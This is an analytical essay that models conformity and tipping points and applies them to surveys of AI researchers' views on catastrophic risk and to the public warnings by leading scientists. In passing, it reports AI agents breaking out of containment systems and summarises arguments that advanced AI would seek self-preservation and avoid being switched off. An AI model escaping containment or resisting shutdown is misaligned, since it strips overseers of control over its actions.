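If 26% of a population hold a view and, per person, express it three times as often as everyone else expresses the alternative, it makes up 51% of what people hear. Conformists who count how often they hear each view will therefore treat it as the majority view.

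A view can even spread by conformity while everyone correctly regards it as a minority view. In an example from Morgan and colleagues, 31% of people do A, they do it 1.5 times as often as others do B, and f is also 1.5. Conformists who count individuals adopt A with probability 23%, so it dies out. Those who count instances think A's share is 40% and adopt it with probability 36%. That is below the share they perceive but above the actual 31%, so A spreads until everybody does it.

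Morgan and colleagues do not claim to know which way people count. On social media, though, it takes effort to notice that twenty alarmed posts, or twenty dismissive ones, came from the same four people. Researchers who have no strong opinion, or who keep their views to themselves, aren't counted.

### Pluralistic ignorance

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most members think. In *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, Lütz and Wardil (2024) give the familiar example of students after a difficult lecture. Nobody asks a question, so each confused student concludes that the others understood. The same could happen in a safety review if every engineer had doubts and took the others' silence for confidence.

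Lütz and Wardil built a model of such meetings. Everybody starts out silent and takes the general silence as the norm. Then, one at a time, each person either acts on their own inclination or copies the others. Someone who copies will speak up with probability

(n/G)^(1 − γ)

where n is the number who have already spoken, G is the size of the group, and γ (gamma) measures how much influence a few early speakers have. In a group of 20 in which one person has spoken, the next person who copies will speak with a probability of 22% if γ is 0.5, and 74% if it is 0.9. After the meeting, some people come to believe whatever they displayed.

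In the simulation, when early speakers had a lot of influence and people copied only occasionally, most of those with something to say said it, though at the start of the next meeting they again thought they were alone. When people copied too often, or early speakers had little influence, those who had kept quiet gradually lost the inclination to speak. Eventually nobody had it, and the gap between private and public opinion closed because the private opinion had disappeared.

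This is a theoretical result with no data behind it. Lütz and Wardil also count everyone inclined to speak as a case of pluralistic ignorance, even if they are right that most of the group disagrees with them. But the model suggests that a lab whose staff routinely keep quiet about their doubts could eventually have no doubters left, and a survey of attitudes would then find nothing wrong.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

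Investigators can find out whether a group misjudges itself by asking its members for their own opinions and for a prediction of everyone else's. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) did this in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main conferences. They said whether they agreed with each of a series of statements, then predicted how many of their colleagues would.

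Their predictions were least accurate about scaling, the practice of improving AI by using more computing power and data. Only 17% agreed that the resources that could exist this century, applied to established techniques, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, they had predicted that 47% would agree.

At f = 2, a newcomer who knew the true share would have a 4% chance of adopting this view, and one who believed the prediction would have a 44% chance. Most of that difference comes from the misperception, because even at f = 1, with no conformity in the strict sense, the chances would be 17% and 47%. The 44% is only an illustration, because it applies the formula to the average guess and individual guesses varied widely.

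By Morgan and colleagues' formula, supporters of scaling would have had to be about 4.3 times as visible as opponents for 17% support to look like 47%. Michael and colleagues think public discussion of scaling at the time may have misrepresented the field. They also mention another possible explanation, that people who are unsure tend to guess near 50%.

There is little sign that the misperception had changed many minds by then. If the respondents had all been conforming to a perceived share of 47%, far more than 17% would have held the view. They may have had their own reasons for rejecting it, since 41% were professors or senior managers with plenty of time to form an opinion. Conformity would probably show more clearly among newcomers, but the survey recorded opinions only once, so it can't show whether theirs changed. Its figures are also dated, because respondents were considering the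 systems and techniques of early 2022.

The version published a year later (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) gives predicted and actual agreement for every statement. Several statements concern risk or ethics, including two about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The researchers deliberately left AGI undefined, but the term usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

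| Statement (shortened) | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling could solve practically any important problem | 47% | 17% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority | 56% | 58% |
| Recent work is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
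| Releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 57% | 59% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
| Governments should regulate the technology | 35% | 41% |

Respondents' average predictions of other researchers' views on AGI and catastrophe were almost exactly right, so the survey does not show pluralistic ignorance on these topics. It is evidence against the idea that NLP researchers in 2022 were privately worried about catastrophe and thought hardly anyone else was.

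How much this evidence counts is less certain. If unsure people guess near 50%, their predictions will look accurate whenever opinion happens to be evenly divided, as it nearly was on AGI. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by one of the organisers, reports that people who tried early versions pushed the wording towards claims they saw as controversial, which made even splits more likely. The catastrophe statement is a slightly better test, since 36% is further from 50%.

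An accurate average can also hide large individual errors. Respondents chose one of five bands, such as 20–40%, and Michael and colleagues took the midpoint of each. The typical prediction was wrong by about 20 percentage points, and people who were completely confident did worst. On regulation, the average prediction was only six points off, but 31% of respondents thought that at most 20% of their colleagues would be in favour, when 41% were.

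The respondents may also have differed from the field they were describing. They made up about 5% of the people who qualified, the United States was over-represented, and more of them had heard about the survey on Twitter than anywhere else. An accurate prediction about the whole field could therefore look wrong when compared with this sample.

Respondents' errors about ethics may matter more for safety culture than their error about scaling. They thought nearly half their colleagues would reduce the main ethical problems to data and accuracy, but only a quarter did. They also predicted that 59% would accept that ethics can conflict with scientific progress, but 74% did. Michael and colleagues worry that an early-career researcher may avoid a topic she considers important because she thinks the community doesn't value it. If she is wrong, the field loses work it would have valued.

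### Newer surveys of colleagues' views

Surveys that ask AI researchers about each other are rare. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) covers about 125 people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that most of their colleagues did. They also predicted that their colleagues would see improving AI's capabilities and making it safe as incompatible goals, but most did not. They underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives.

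This is closer to pluralistic ignorance than anything the language researchers said about AGI. On each of these points, alignment researchers thought their community was more alarmed than the survey respondents were, perhaps because the most alarmed people write the most. This error could affect what people work on. For example, a researcher who believes all her colleagues expect AGI within five years may drop a project that would take eight years.

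The same respondents predicted very accurately which research directions their colleagues considered promising. That may be because people reveal their opinion of a research direction by working on it, but can keep their expectations about the future to themselves. However, AE Studio recruited almost everyone through two online forums, so the predictions may have been more accurate about the whole community than about the volunteers who replied. CaML, a group that polls people on disputed questions in alignment, also reports that people have very different ideas of where the alignment community stands.

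### Thresholds and critical mass

Conformity usually protects a majority, but sometimes a minority quickly overturns the majority. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how this could happen by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in.

In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, one will publicly criticise their employer's safety record alone, another will do it once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on up to somebody who needs 99. The first critic prompts the second, the two of them prompt the third, and eventually all 100 have spoken. If the researcher who needed one predecessor needs two instead, the first critic speaks and nobody follows. The two groups would look almost identical in a survey of attitudes, even though one produces 100 critics and the other produces one.

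Thresholds also help explain why pluralistic ignorance can last and then end suddenly. People respond to what others visibly do, so a widely shared worry may have no effect until someone with a very low threshold expresses it.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked for a critical mass in the laboratory. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, the researchers formed ten groups of 20 people and paid the members to agree on a linguistic convention. Once a group had settled on one, the experimenters' confederates began pushing for an alternative. These confederates were a committed minority, meaning people who hold a variant and do not give it up under social pressure.

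In experiments by Centola and colleagues (2018), committed minorities consistently overturned their group's convention when they made up at least 25% of the group, and failed when they were smaller. In a group of 20, having five committed members rather than four could therefore decide the outcome. Any member of a group could interact with any other, according to the study's supplementary materials. AI researchers are not mixed so evenly. A minority of 10% across the field might be 40% of one lab and absent from another, and could change the first lab's conventions without affecting the second.

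### Deriving the tipping share

The conformity formula gives a tipping point of its own once it includes committed people. Let c be the share of the group who are committed to A and never change. Everybody else chooses afresh in each round, so the share who hold A in the next round is

x′ = c + (1 − c) × P(A)

Support stops changing when x′ equals x. At f = 2, that happens when everyone holds A, and also at any solution of

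2x² − (1 + c)x + c = 0

This equation has real solutions only if (1 + c)² is at least 8c, which holds when the share c is at most 3 − 2√2, or about 17%. Below that share, support for A stalls on the way up, but above it the equation has no solution where support could stall, so A takes over.

Suppose that 15% of a lab's researchers are committed to delaying any release until an outside team has tested the model, and nobody else supports this at first. The equation has solutions at 20% and 37.5%. Support rises to 20% and stops there, because at that level the uncommitted researchers adopt the view with a probability of only 6%, which adds 5 percentage points to the committed 15. But if something else, such as a frightening test result or the backing of an admired scientist, lifted support above 37.5%, conformity would raise it to 100%.

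With 20% committed, support takes eight rounds to reach 48% and only four more to reach 99%. After three rounds it is at 30%, and an observer could easily conclude that the campaign had stalled.

The tipping share depends heavily on f:

| Strength of conformity (f) | Committed share needed to take over |
|---|---|
| 1 | any |
| 1.1 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 11% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 25% |

At f = 1 there is no tipping point. Committed members never switch and everybody else copies at random, so a committed 5% would grow to about half the group after 13 rounds. Conformity allows a majority to hold out, and the stronger it is, the larger the minority needed to dislodge that majority. As far as anyone knows, the match between f = 3 and the 25% in Centola and colleagues' experiment is a coincidence, since their participants were playing a coordination game and nobody fitted this formula to their choices.

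The tipping share also depends on visibility. If people hear supporters of A twice as often as they hear everyone else, the tipping share at f = 2 falls from 17% to about 6%. If they hear supporters of A half as often, it rises to about 38%. A lab that discouraged staff from discussing safety concerns could therefore make it much harder for a minority to tip the group, without changing anyone's opinion.

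The model so far has committed people on only one side, which is unrealistic for AI risk. Some researchers will not give up the view that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and others are just as committed to the view that this is nonsense. Suppose that 20% of a group are committed to A and 15% to B. At f = 2, the 20% would have won without committed opponents, but now support for A stalls at about 30%. The model predicts a long stalemate between the two camps over a fairly wide range of numbers.

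Nobody knows f for AI researchers, and it may differ between subjects and between labs, so none of these percentages is a forecast. The 25% from the experiment is not a forecast either, because Centola and colleagues' participants earned money by agreeing with each other and had no stake in which convention won. They were choosing names, which are useful only if other people use them, whereas a belief that AI could escape human control may be true even if only one person holds it, and new evidence can change that belief at any time.

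Some safety practices are more like names. For example, a common format for reporting dangerous-capability tests becomes more useful as more labs adopt it, and most engineers would probably accept any of several formats. A committed quarter of the field might well get its preferred format adopted but fail to persuade anyone that the test results are alarming.

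## What surveys of AI researchers show

Several large surveys since 2016 show only faint signs that AI researchers pick up their opinions on risk from admired colleagues or from the majority. If they did, opinion might move after famous people speak out, or drift towards whichever view is already ahead. Support for more safety research rose a lot between 2016 and 2022 and then barely moved. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell over a period in which famous researchers began warning about it. The samples changed from one survey to the next, and nobody designed these surveys to find out who influenced whom.

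### Three waves of conference authors

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, runs the best-known series of surveys. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated a 2016 survey with almost identical questions, and both went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 survey and a third one. The journal version appeared in October 2025, but its newest answers date from October 2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then.

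In 2022 the team invited a random half of the people who had published at the two conferences the year before, and 738 took part, 17% of those contacted. In 2023 they invited everyone who had published at any of six venues in 2022. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, or 15%. They offered $50 for taking part and said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on risk would not be more likely to respond.

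Respondents answered one question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. For another, they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
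|---|---|---|---|
| Want more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Number who answered | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |
| Give extremely bad outcomes at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Mean probability of extremely bad outcomes | – | 14% | 9% |
| Median probability of extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Number who answered | – | 559 | 2,704 |

The 19-point rise in support for safety research between 2016 and 2022 is much too large to be due to chance, even with such small samples. The two-point rise after 2022 could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about six points either way.

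Answers to the question also depend on how much safety research already exists. A researcher who wants a fixed amount will ask for more while there is too little, and for about the same once the field reaches that amount. If safety research was expanding between the waves, the amount researchers wanted could have grown even though the share asking for more stayed at 70%.

Researchers who want society to do more about AI safety do not necessarily work on it themselves. Grace and colleagues also gave respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work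 on today than other problems.

In the 2023 wave, prestigious researchers were no more worried than the rest by one measure. Among all respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, compared with 59% of those with over 1,000 citations and 56% of those with over 10,000. Copying prestigious researchers would raise average concern only if they were more worried than the rest. These figures don't rule out that a few famous individuals moved opinion by attracting most of the attention, since three or four people hardly affect a survey average.

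Frontier labs are probably under-represented. When the survey team compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The academics and industry researchers who responded gave the same median probability of an extremely bad outcome, 5%.

### Before and after the public warnings

Between the second and third survey waves, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell by ten percentage points, about twice the margin of error. Prominent AI researchers signed widely publicised warnings in spring 2023, between those two waves, so the share should have risen if prestige spreads concern quickly.

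Respondents shifted slightly away from predicting extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so this was not simply a turn towards optimism. They also expected powerful AI sooner. In 2022 they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and in 2023 they brought that date forward to 2047.

Some of the fall may come from changes in who answered. Many people abandoned the 2022 survey partway, and only 559 of the 738 respondents answered the question about outcomes, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If everyone who didn't answer in 2022 would have put the chance below 10%, the 2022 figure would have been 36% and there would have been no fall. That assumption is extreme, but people who find questions about extinction silly are probably more likely to stop answering.

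The four new venues also complicate the comparison. Grace and colleagues say that authors from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample, but they published a detailed comparison only for forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. About 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at the original conferences. The new venues would explain the whole fall only if 24% of the remaining respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, half the rate among respondents from the original conferences. A gap that wide seems unlikely, though a narrower one could explain part of the fall.

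The 2023 sample also left out some of the people the warnings were most likely to influence. Everyone in it had published in 2022, so it could not include students who entered the field because of the warnings. The comparison tests only whether established authors changed their minds within about five months.

Support for safety research provides a slightly better test of the warnings' effect, because earlier surveys show how fast it was already growing. Support rose from about 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, which means the odds grew about 14% a year. Another 14 months at that pace would have brought support to 71%, and the 2023 figure was 70%. The warnings had no visible effect on the trend, though the margin of error could hide an effect of several percentage points.

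In 2022, 59% of respondents thought people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. In 2023, 55% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the warnings had made concern respectable among researchers, this figure should have dropped sharply.

These results count against the idea that the warnings quickly made the average researcher more worried. The warnings may still have had an effect, because nobody knows what researchers would have answered without them. OpenAI also released ChatGPT between the two waves, and daily use of it may have made AI seem more ordinary to some people and more alarming to others.

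### Asking what worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about how much researchers fear catastrophe. The University College London (UCL) team took names from AI papers on a site where researchers post work before peer review. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 of these authors to take a survey. About 7.6% started it, and the final data cover 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited.

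In one survey, respondents were asked what worried them most about AI, and their 3,718 written answers were sorted into about 50 categories. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by inappropriate use at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Only 3.4% named existential risk, the danger that AI will cause human extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe.

The 3.4% covers only one of several related categories. Alignment and control came up in 4.0% of answers, advanced AI in 2.0%, unspecified fears about safety in 1.6% and human disempowerment in 1.0%. Together these categories cover at most 12% of answers, since the team could put one answer in up to three categories. Even 12% would be a small minority, though larger than any single category on the list.

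O'Donovan and colleagues think the framing of the AI Impacts survey undermines its findings. They object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if their expertise gave them special knowledge of the future, asks them for a probability of human extinction, and leaves little room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that the organisation focuses on existential risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replies to critics that people have underestimated the survey's robustness because of misunderstandings, which may have arisen partly because the organisation described its 2022 methods too briefly. She also mentions a 2024 wave, with results to follow.

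The objection to probabilities is partly justified. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of unlikely events. Experts' answers may vary less, but a researcher who has never thought about extinction may write 5% just because it seems like a small number. Wording may also explain why a 2019 survey of 524 conference authors produced a median of only 2% for extremely bad outcomes. AI Impacts warns that the survey's organisers had changed many of the questions, so the lower figure can't be read as a change in opinion.

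An open question has its own bias, because it counts only each person's first choice. A researcher might see a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in thirty years, and also be certain that it is already filling the internet with fakes. She would be among the 38% in the AI Impacts survey but not the 3.4% in the UCL survey. The AI Impacts respondents might well have answered the UCL question much as the UCL respondents did. When they rated eleven scenarios, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other scenario.

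In its question, AI Impacts also told respondents to assume that machines will surpass humans, whereas 24% of the UCL respondents disagreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. Of those who disagreed, 1% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable.

The open question may be more informative about social learning than the probabilities. Newcomers can copy only what they notice, and a person's first worry is probably a better guide to what they mention in casual conversation than a private probability is. If 38% of a department put the risk of disaster at 10% or more but few would raise it unprompted, a new student could reasonably conclude that nobody there took it seriously. A student who relied on the news might conclude the opposite if, as O'Donovan and colleagues think, a few powerful voices dominate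 public debate and draw attention to extremes.

Many researchers think their views differ from their field's. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would surpass humans, 56% said a moderate amount or a lot. Some of them must be right that they disagree, since opinions on timing vary widely.

### Familiarity with the arguments

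In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out whether researchers who are unworried about AI risk have weighed the arguments or never come across them. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The survey's 111 respondents were mostly academics and made up about 10% of those invited.

Respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. Not everyone was consistent. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks were overstated,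 so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low.)

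People who knew the concept were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That would be content bias, with people becoming concerned once they meet the arguments. But people who are already worried may read more about safety. Or researchers may join a group of safety specialists and pick up its vocabulary and opinions together, which would be social learning. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, many of them from a fellowship programme. They knew the terms and were much more worried than the rest, so they alone could have produced much of this weak correlation.

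Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four texts, assigned at random: Stuart Russell on AI alignment, a broader warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned no catastrophe. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the texts clearly changed their opinions. With 87 people remaining at that stage, or about 22 per text, only a large shift would have been detectable.

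The result is a little discouraging for anyone hoping that a famous expert's article will persuade sceptics. But Russell's text differed from the others in its argument as well as its author, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prestige.

### Deference and the newest surveys

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard addressed social learning more directly in a 2025 survey of 2,352 AI scientists, because they measured deference to scientific authority. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, they grouped respondents by how they saw AI's risks and benefits, and tested whether these perceptions were linked to deference, political ideology and news consumption. The largest group, 41%, saw high risks and high benefits. Another 21% were positive and about 10% were sceptical.

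Deference to scientific authority is a general willingness to trust scientists. It differs from prestige bias because someone who trusts scientists in general must still choose between Geoffrey Hinton's view of AI risk and Yann LeCun's. When the respondents are scientists themselves, it may also reflect confidence in their own profession.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. They recruited 272 experts, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For 18 of 24 types of risk, the experts gave on average at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were.

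This doesn't mean that AI researchers became far more alarmed after 2023. The study counted a million deaths, $100 billion of financial losses or comparable damage to society as a catastrophe, all far short of extinction. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, including policy advisers, and some had volunteered. They also rated only the risks they knew about, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may be the risks that worry the panelists most.

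Saeri and colleagues say the Delphi method reduces both conformity and the influence of status. Anonymity should stop panel members from deferring to a famous colleague, but they could still conform to the majority because they saw charts of everyone's answers between rounds. They also saw other people's reasons, so a member who moved towards the majority might have been persuaded by an argument. The study's data are public. If they include each person's answers in every round, somebody could check whether people moved towards the majority, and whether they moved more readily when the majority was larger.

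For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025. Among practitioners, 46% thought AI's present effect on society was negative and 51% expected its future effect to be negative. Among the public, the figures were 83% and 77%.

Loakman and Lin probably reached an unusually negative group of people. They recruited through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a site where people exchange survey responses, and 83% of the public in their survey took a negative view. In the official British survey that O'Donovan and colleagues used for comparison, 28% of the public thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. The practitioners in Loakman and Lin's survey may have been unusually negative too. The difference between their 46% and the 9% of researchers in the UCL survey who thought the risks outweighed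 the benefits therefore may not mean that researchers became more negative about their own work within a year.

### What adoption curves can reveal

Support for safety research rose from 49% to 68% and then 70%, which looks like the upper half of an S-shaped curve. Opinion could follow this curve because the idea spread from person to person, or because researchers each reached the conclusion independently, a few early, most in the middle years and some late. Three data points with wide margins of error can't distinguish between these explanations, or even show that growth has slowed.

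A more specific test for conformity plots the chance that someone adopts a view against the share of people who already hold it. Conformity should make this curve S-shaped, but Acerbi and colleagues found that the curve can be S-shaped without conformity.

A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose that two research communities each start out evenly divided over some view, and that each member copies one of five admired researchers, chosen at random. In the first community, four of the five hold the view, so members adopt it with a probability of 80%, and its share climbs from 50% towards 80%. When the share passes 60%, the chance of adoption is still 80%. In the second community, only one of the five holds the view, so its share falls, and when it passes 40%, the chance of adoption is 20%. An analyst who combined the two communities would find people adopting the majority position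 more often than its share would predict, whether the view's share was above or below 50%, although nobody had paid attention to the majority.

Paul Smaldino, Lucy Aplin and Damien Farine disagreed with Acerbi and colleagues in their 2018 paper *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*. Whichever side is right in general, S-shaped curves seem likely to arise often without conformity in AI research, because a few people receive a great deal of the attention and the competing views on risk surely differ in how persuasive people find them. An S-shaped curve from this field would therefore be weak evidence of conformity.

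Views that few people hold offer a better test, because conformity makes newcomers less likely to adopt a rare view, while a preference for the view makes them more likely to adopt it, however rare it is. If 20% of a group hold a view, a newcomer has a 6% chance of adopting it under strict conformity (with an exponent of 2 in the formula from the previous section). If newcomers instead copy at random but find the view 50% more attractive than its rival, the chance is 27%.

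By this reasoning, conformity is unlikely to explain the rise after 2016. Supporters of more safety research made up 49%, so conformity between two options would have slightly lowered their share. Conformity could have raised it only if supporters looked like the majority, perhaps because the other researchers were split between wanting the same amount and wanting less, or because supporters were more visible.

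### How a weak preference can beat the majority

Content bias can be much weaker than social influence and still determine the outcome, because it pushes in the same direction every time somebody makes a choice. To see how the two interact, let w be the number of times more attractive view A is than its rival. The conformity formula then becomes

P(A) = w × x^f / (w × x^f + (1 − x)^f)

where x is A's current share and f the strength of conformity. Each round of copying still raises A's odds to the power f, but then multiplies them by w. With random copying (f = 1), the odds simply grow by a factor of w each round.

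This formula gives the 14% annual growth in support for safety research between 2016 and 2022 if researchers chose afresh once a year, copied colleagues at random and found the case for safety research 14% more attractive than the case against. The model doesn't assume that researchers copy admired scientists or follow the majority. Any explanation based on prestige has to explain the growth better than this very simple model does, though the model isn't necessarily correct.

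When people also conform, the more attractive view has to reach a certain share before it can grow:

| Strength of conformity (f) | 10% more attractive | 50% more attractive | Twice as attractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any share | any share | any share |
| 1.1 | 28% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 45% | 31% | 20% |
| 2 | 48% | 40% | 33% |

A view that is only 10% more attractive can overturn a 70% majority when conformity is weak, but when conformity is strong, the same preference matters only if the two sides are almost equal. The argument that content outweighs social influence therefore depends on f being close to or below 1, as it was among the visitors to Edinburgh Zoo.

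Prestige also limits how far a view can spread. If everybody copies ten admired researchers and eight of them hold a view, support climbs to 80% and stays there until one of the ten changes their mind. A slight preference for the view keeps raising support until almost everyone agrees.

The more attractive view is not necessarily true. In some labs it may be the comfortable belief that one's work is harmless, and concern about risk would then gradually decline by the same arithmetic.

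### A survey that could detect copying

Each wave of the AI Impacts survey used a fresh sample, so the results show only the net change in opinion. When support stays near 70%, perhaps nobody has changed their mind, or perhaps 15% of researchers have moved in each direction, influenced by different people. Distinguishing these cases would require surveying the same researchers repeatedly.

The survey would also have to ask researchers whom they listen to. In the first interview, respondents could name the five people whose judgment on AI risk they trust most, estimate what share of their colleagues hold each view, and list the recent results they have read. The investigators would then wait for one of the trusted people to change position in public. Suppose support for some safety measure later rose from 60% to 72% among respondents who had named that person, and from 58% to 65% among those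 who had read the same results but had not named them. The five-point difference between the two increases would be a first estimate of the effect of prestige.

Even this estimate could mislead, because people tend to trust those who already think as they do, and like-minded people might respond to new evidence in the same way. A randomised experiment within the survey would avoid this problem. Investigators could show one group a new safety result, a second a well-known researcher's opinion without the result, a third both, and a fourth neither. They could also tell some respondents, but not others, what share of their colleagues hold a view.

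Such an experiment would need about 1,250 respondents in each group, or 5,000 in all, to reliably detect a rise from 70% to 75%. That is more than either the AI Impacts survey or the UCL data included. Detecting a ten-point rise would take only about 290 in each group. Newcomers should copy others the most, so a study of them might need fewer people.

The closest existing model for a study of copying is LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round on risk that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel is too mixed to represent machine learning researchers, but it already has the monthly schedule such a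 study would need. Adding a question about whose judgment members trust would take each of them a couple of minutes.

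## Whether leading researchers' public positions changed the field

Between 2022 and 2026, the share of papers about AI safety at three of the main machine learning conferences rose from about 1% to more than 8%. During those years Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, began warning that AI could end in catastrophe, and tens of thousands of people signed public statements of concern. These warnings may not explain the rise, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months before them, and Bengio says that ChatGPT changed his mind.

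### What the three laureates did

Bengio recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) that he reviewed a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control of advanced AI. He followed the argument but carried on as before, because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at reasoning, even though OpenAI had probably done little more than make the system larger and train it for longer. Bengio had also spent two years on a method that might supply some of what AI still lacked. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence.

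Three years later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) gives a less flattering reason for the delay. He writes that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and assumed that others would fix any serious problem in time.

His account suggests that evidence changed his position more than prestige did. Russell, a distinguished colleague, had put the argument to him in 2019, but he did not act on it until he saw a working product, ChatGPT. People sometimes misjudge what influenced them, though, and a scientist would probably rather say that he followed the evidence than that he followed a friend. Russell's argument may also have mattered more than the timing suggests, since someone who had never heard it might have seen ChatGPT as only a useful chatbot.

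On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio signed it. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the letter had more than 1,800 signatures by the end of the following week, though four AI experts whose work it cited had expressed concern.

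Hinton left Google at the start of May to draw attention to the dangers of AI, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kestin and Soares, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

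Yann LeCun, the third laureate, has disagreed throughout. In 2023 he called people who warned of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers", according to *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be*, a forum post from that May. TechSpot reported that, while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he said large language models were not as smart as a house cat. He had not softened by autumn 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke out of the systems meant to contain them. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, in badly designed enclosures, and that the incidents were entirely preventable.

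In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed a second Future of Life Institute statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported over 1,500 signatories.

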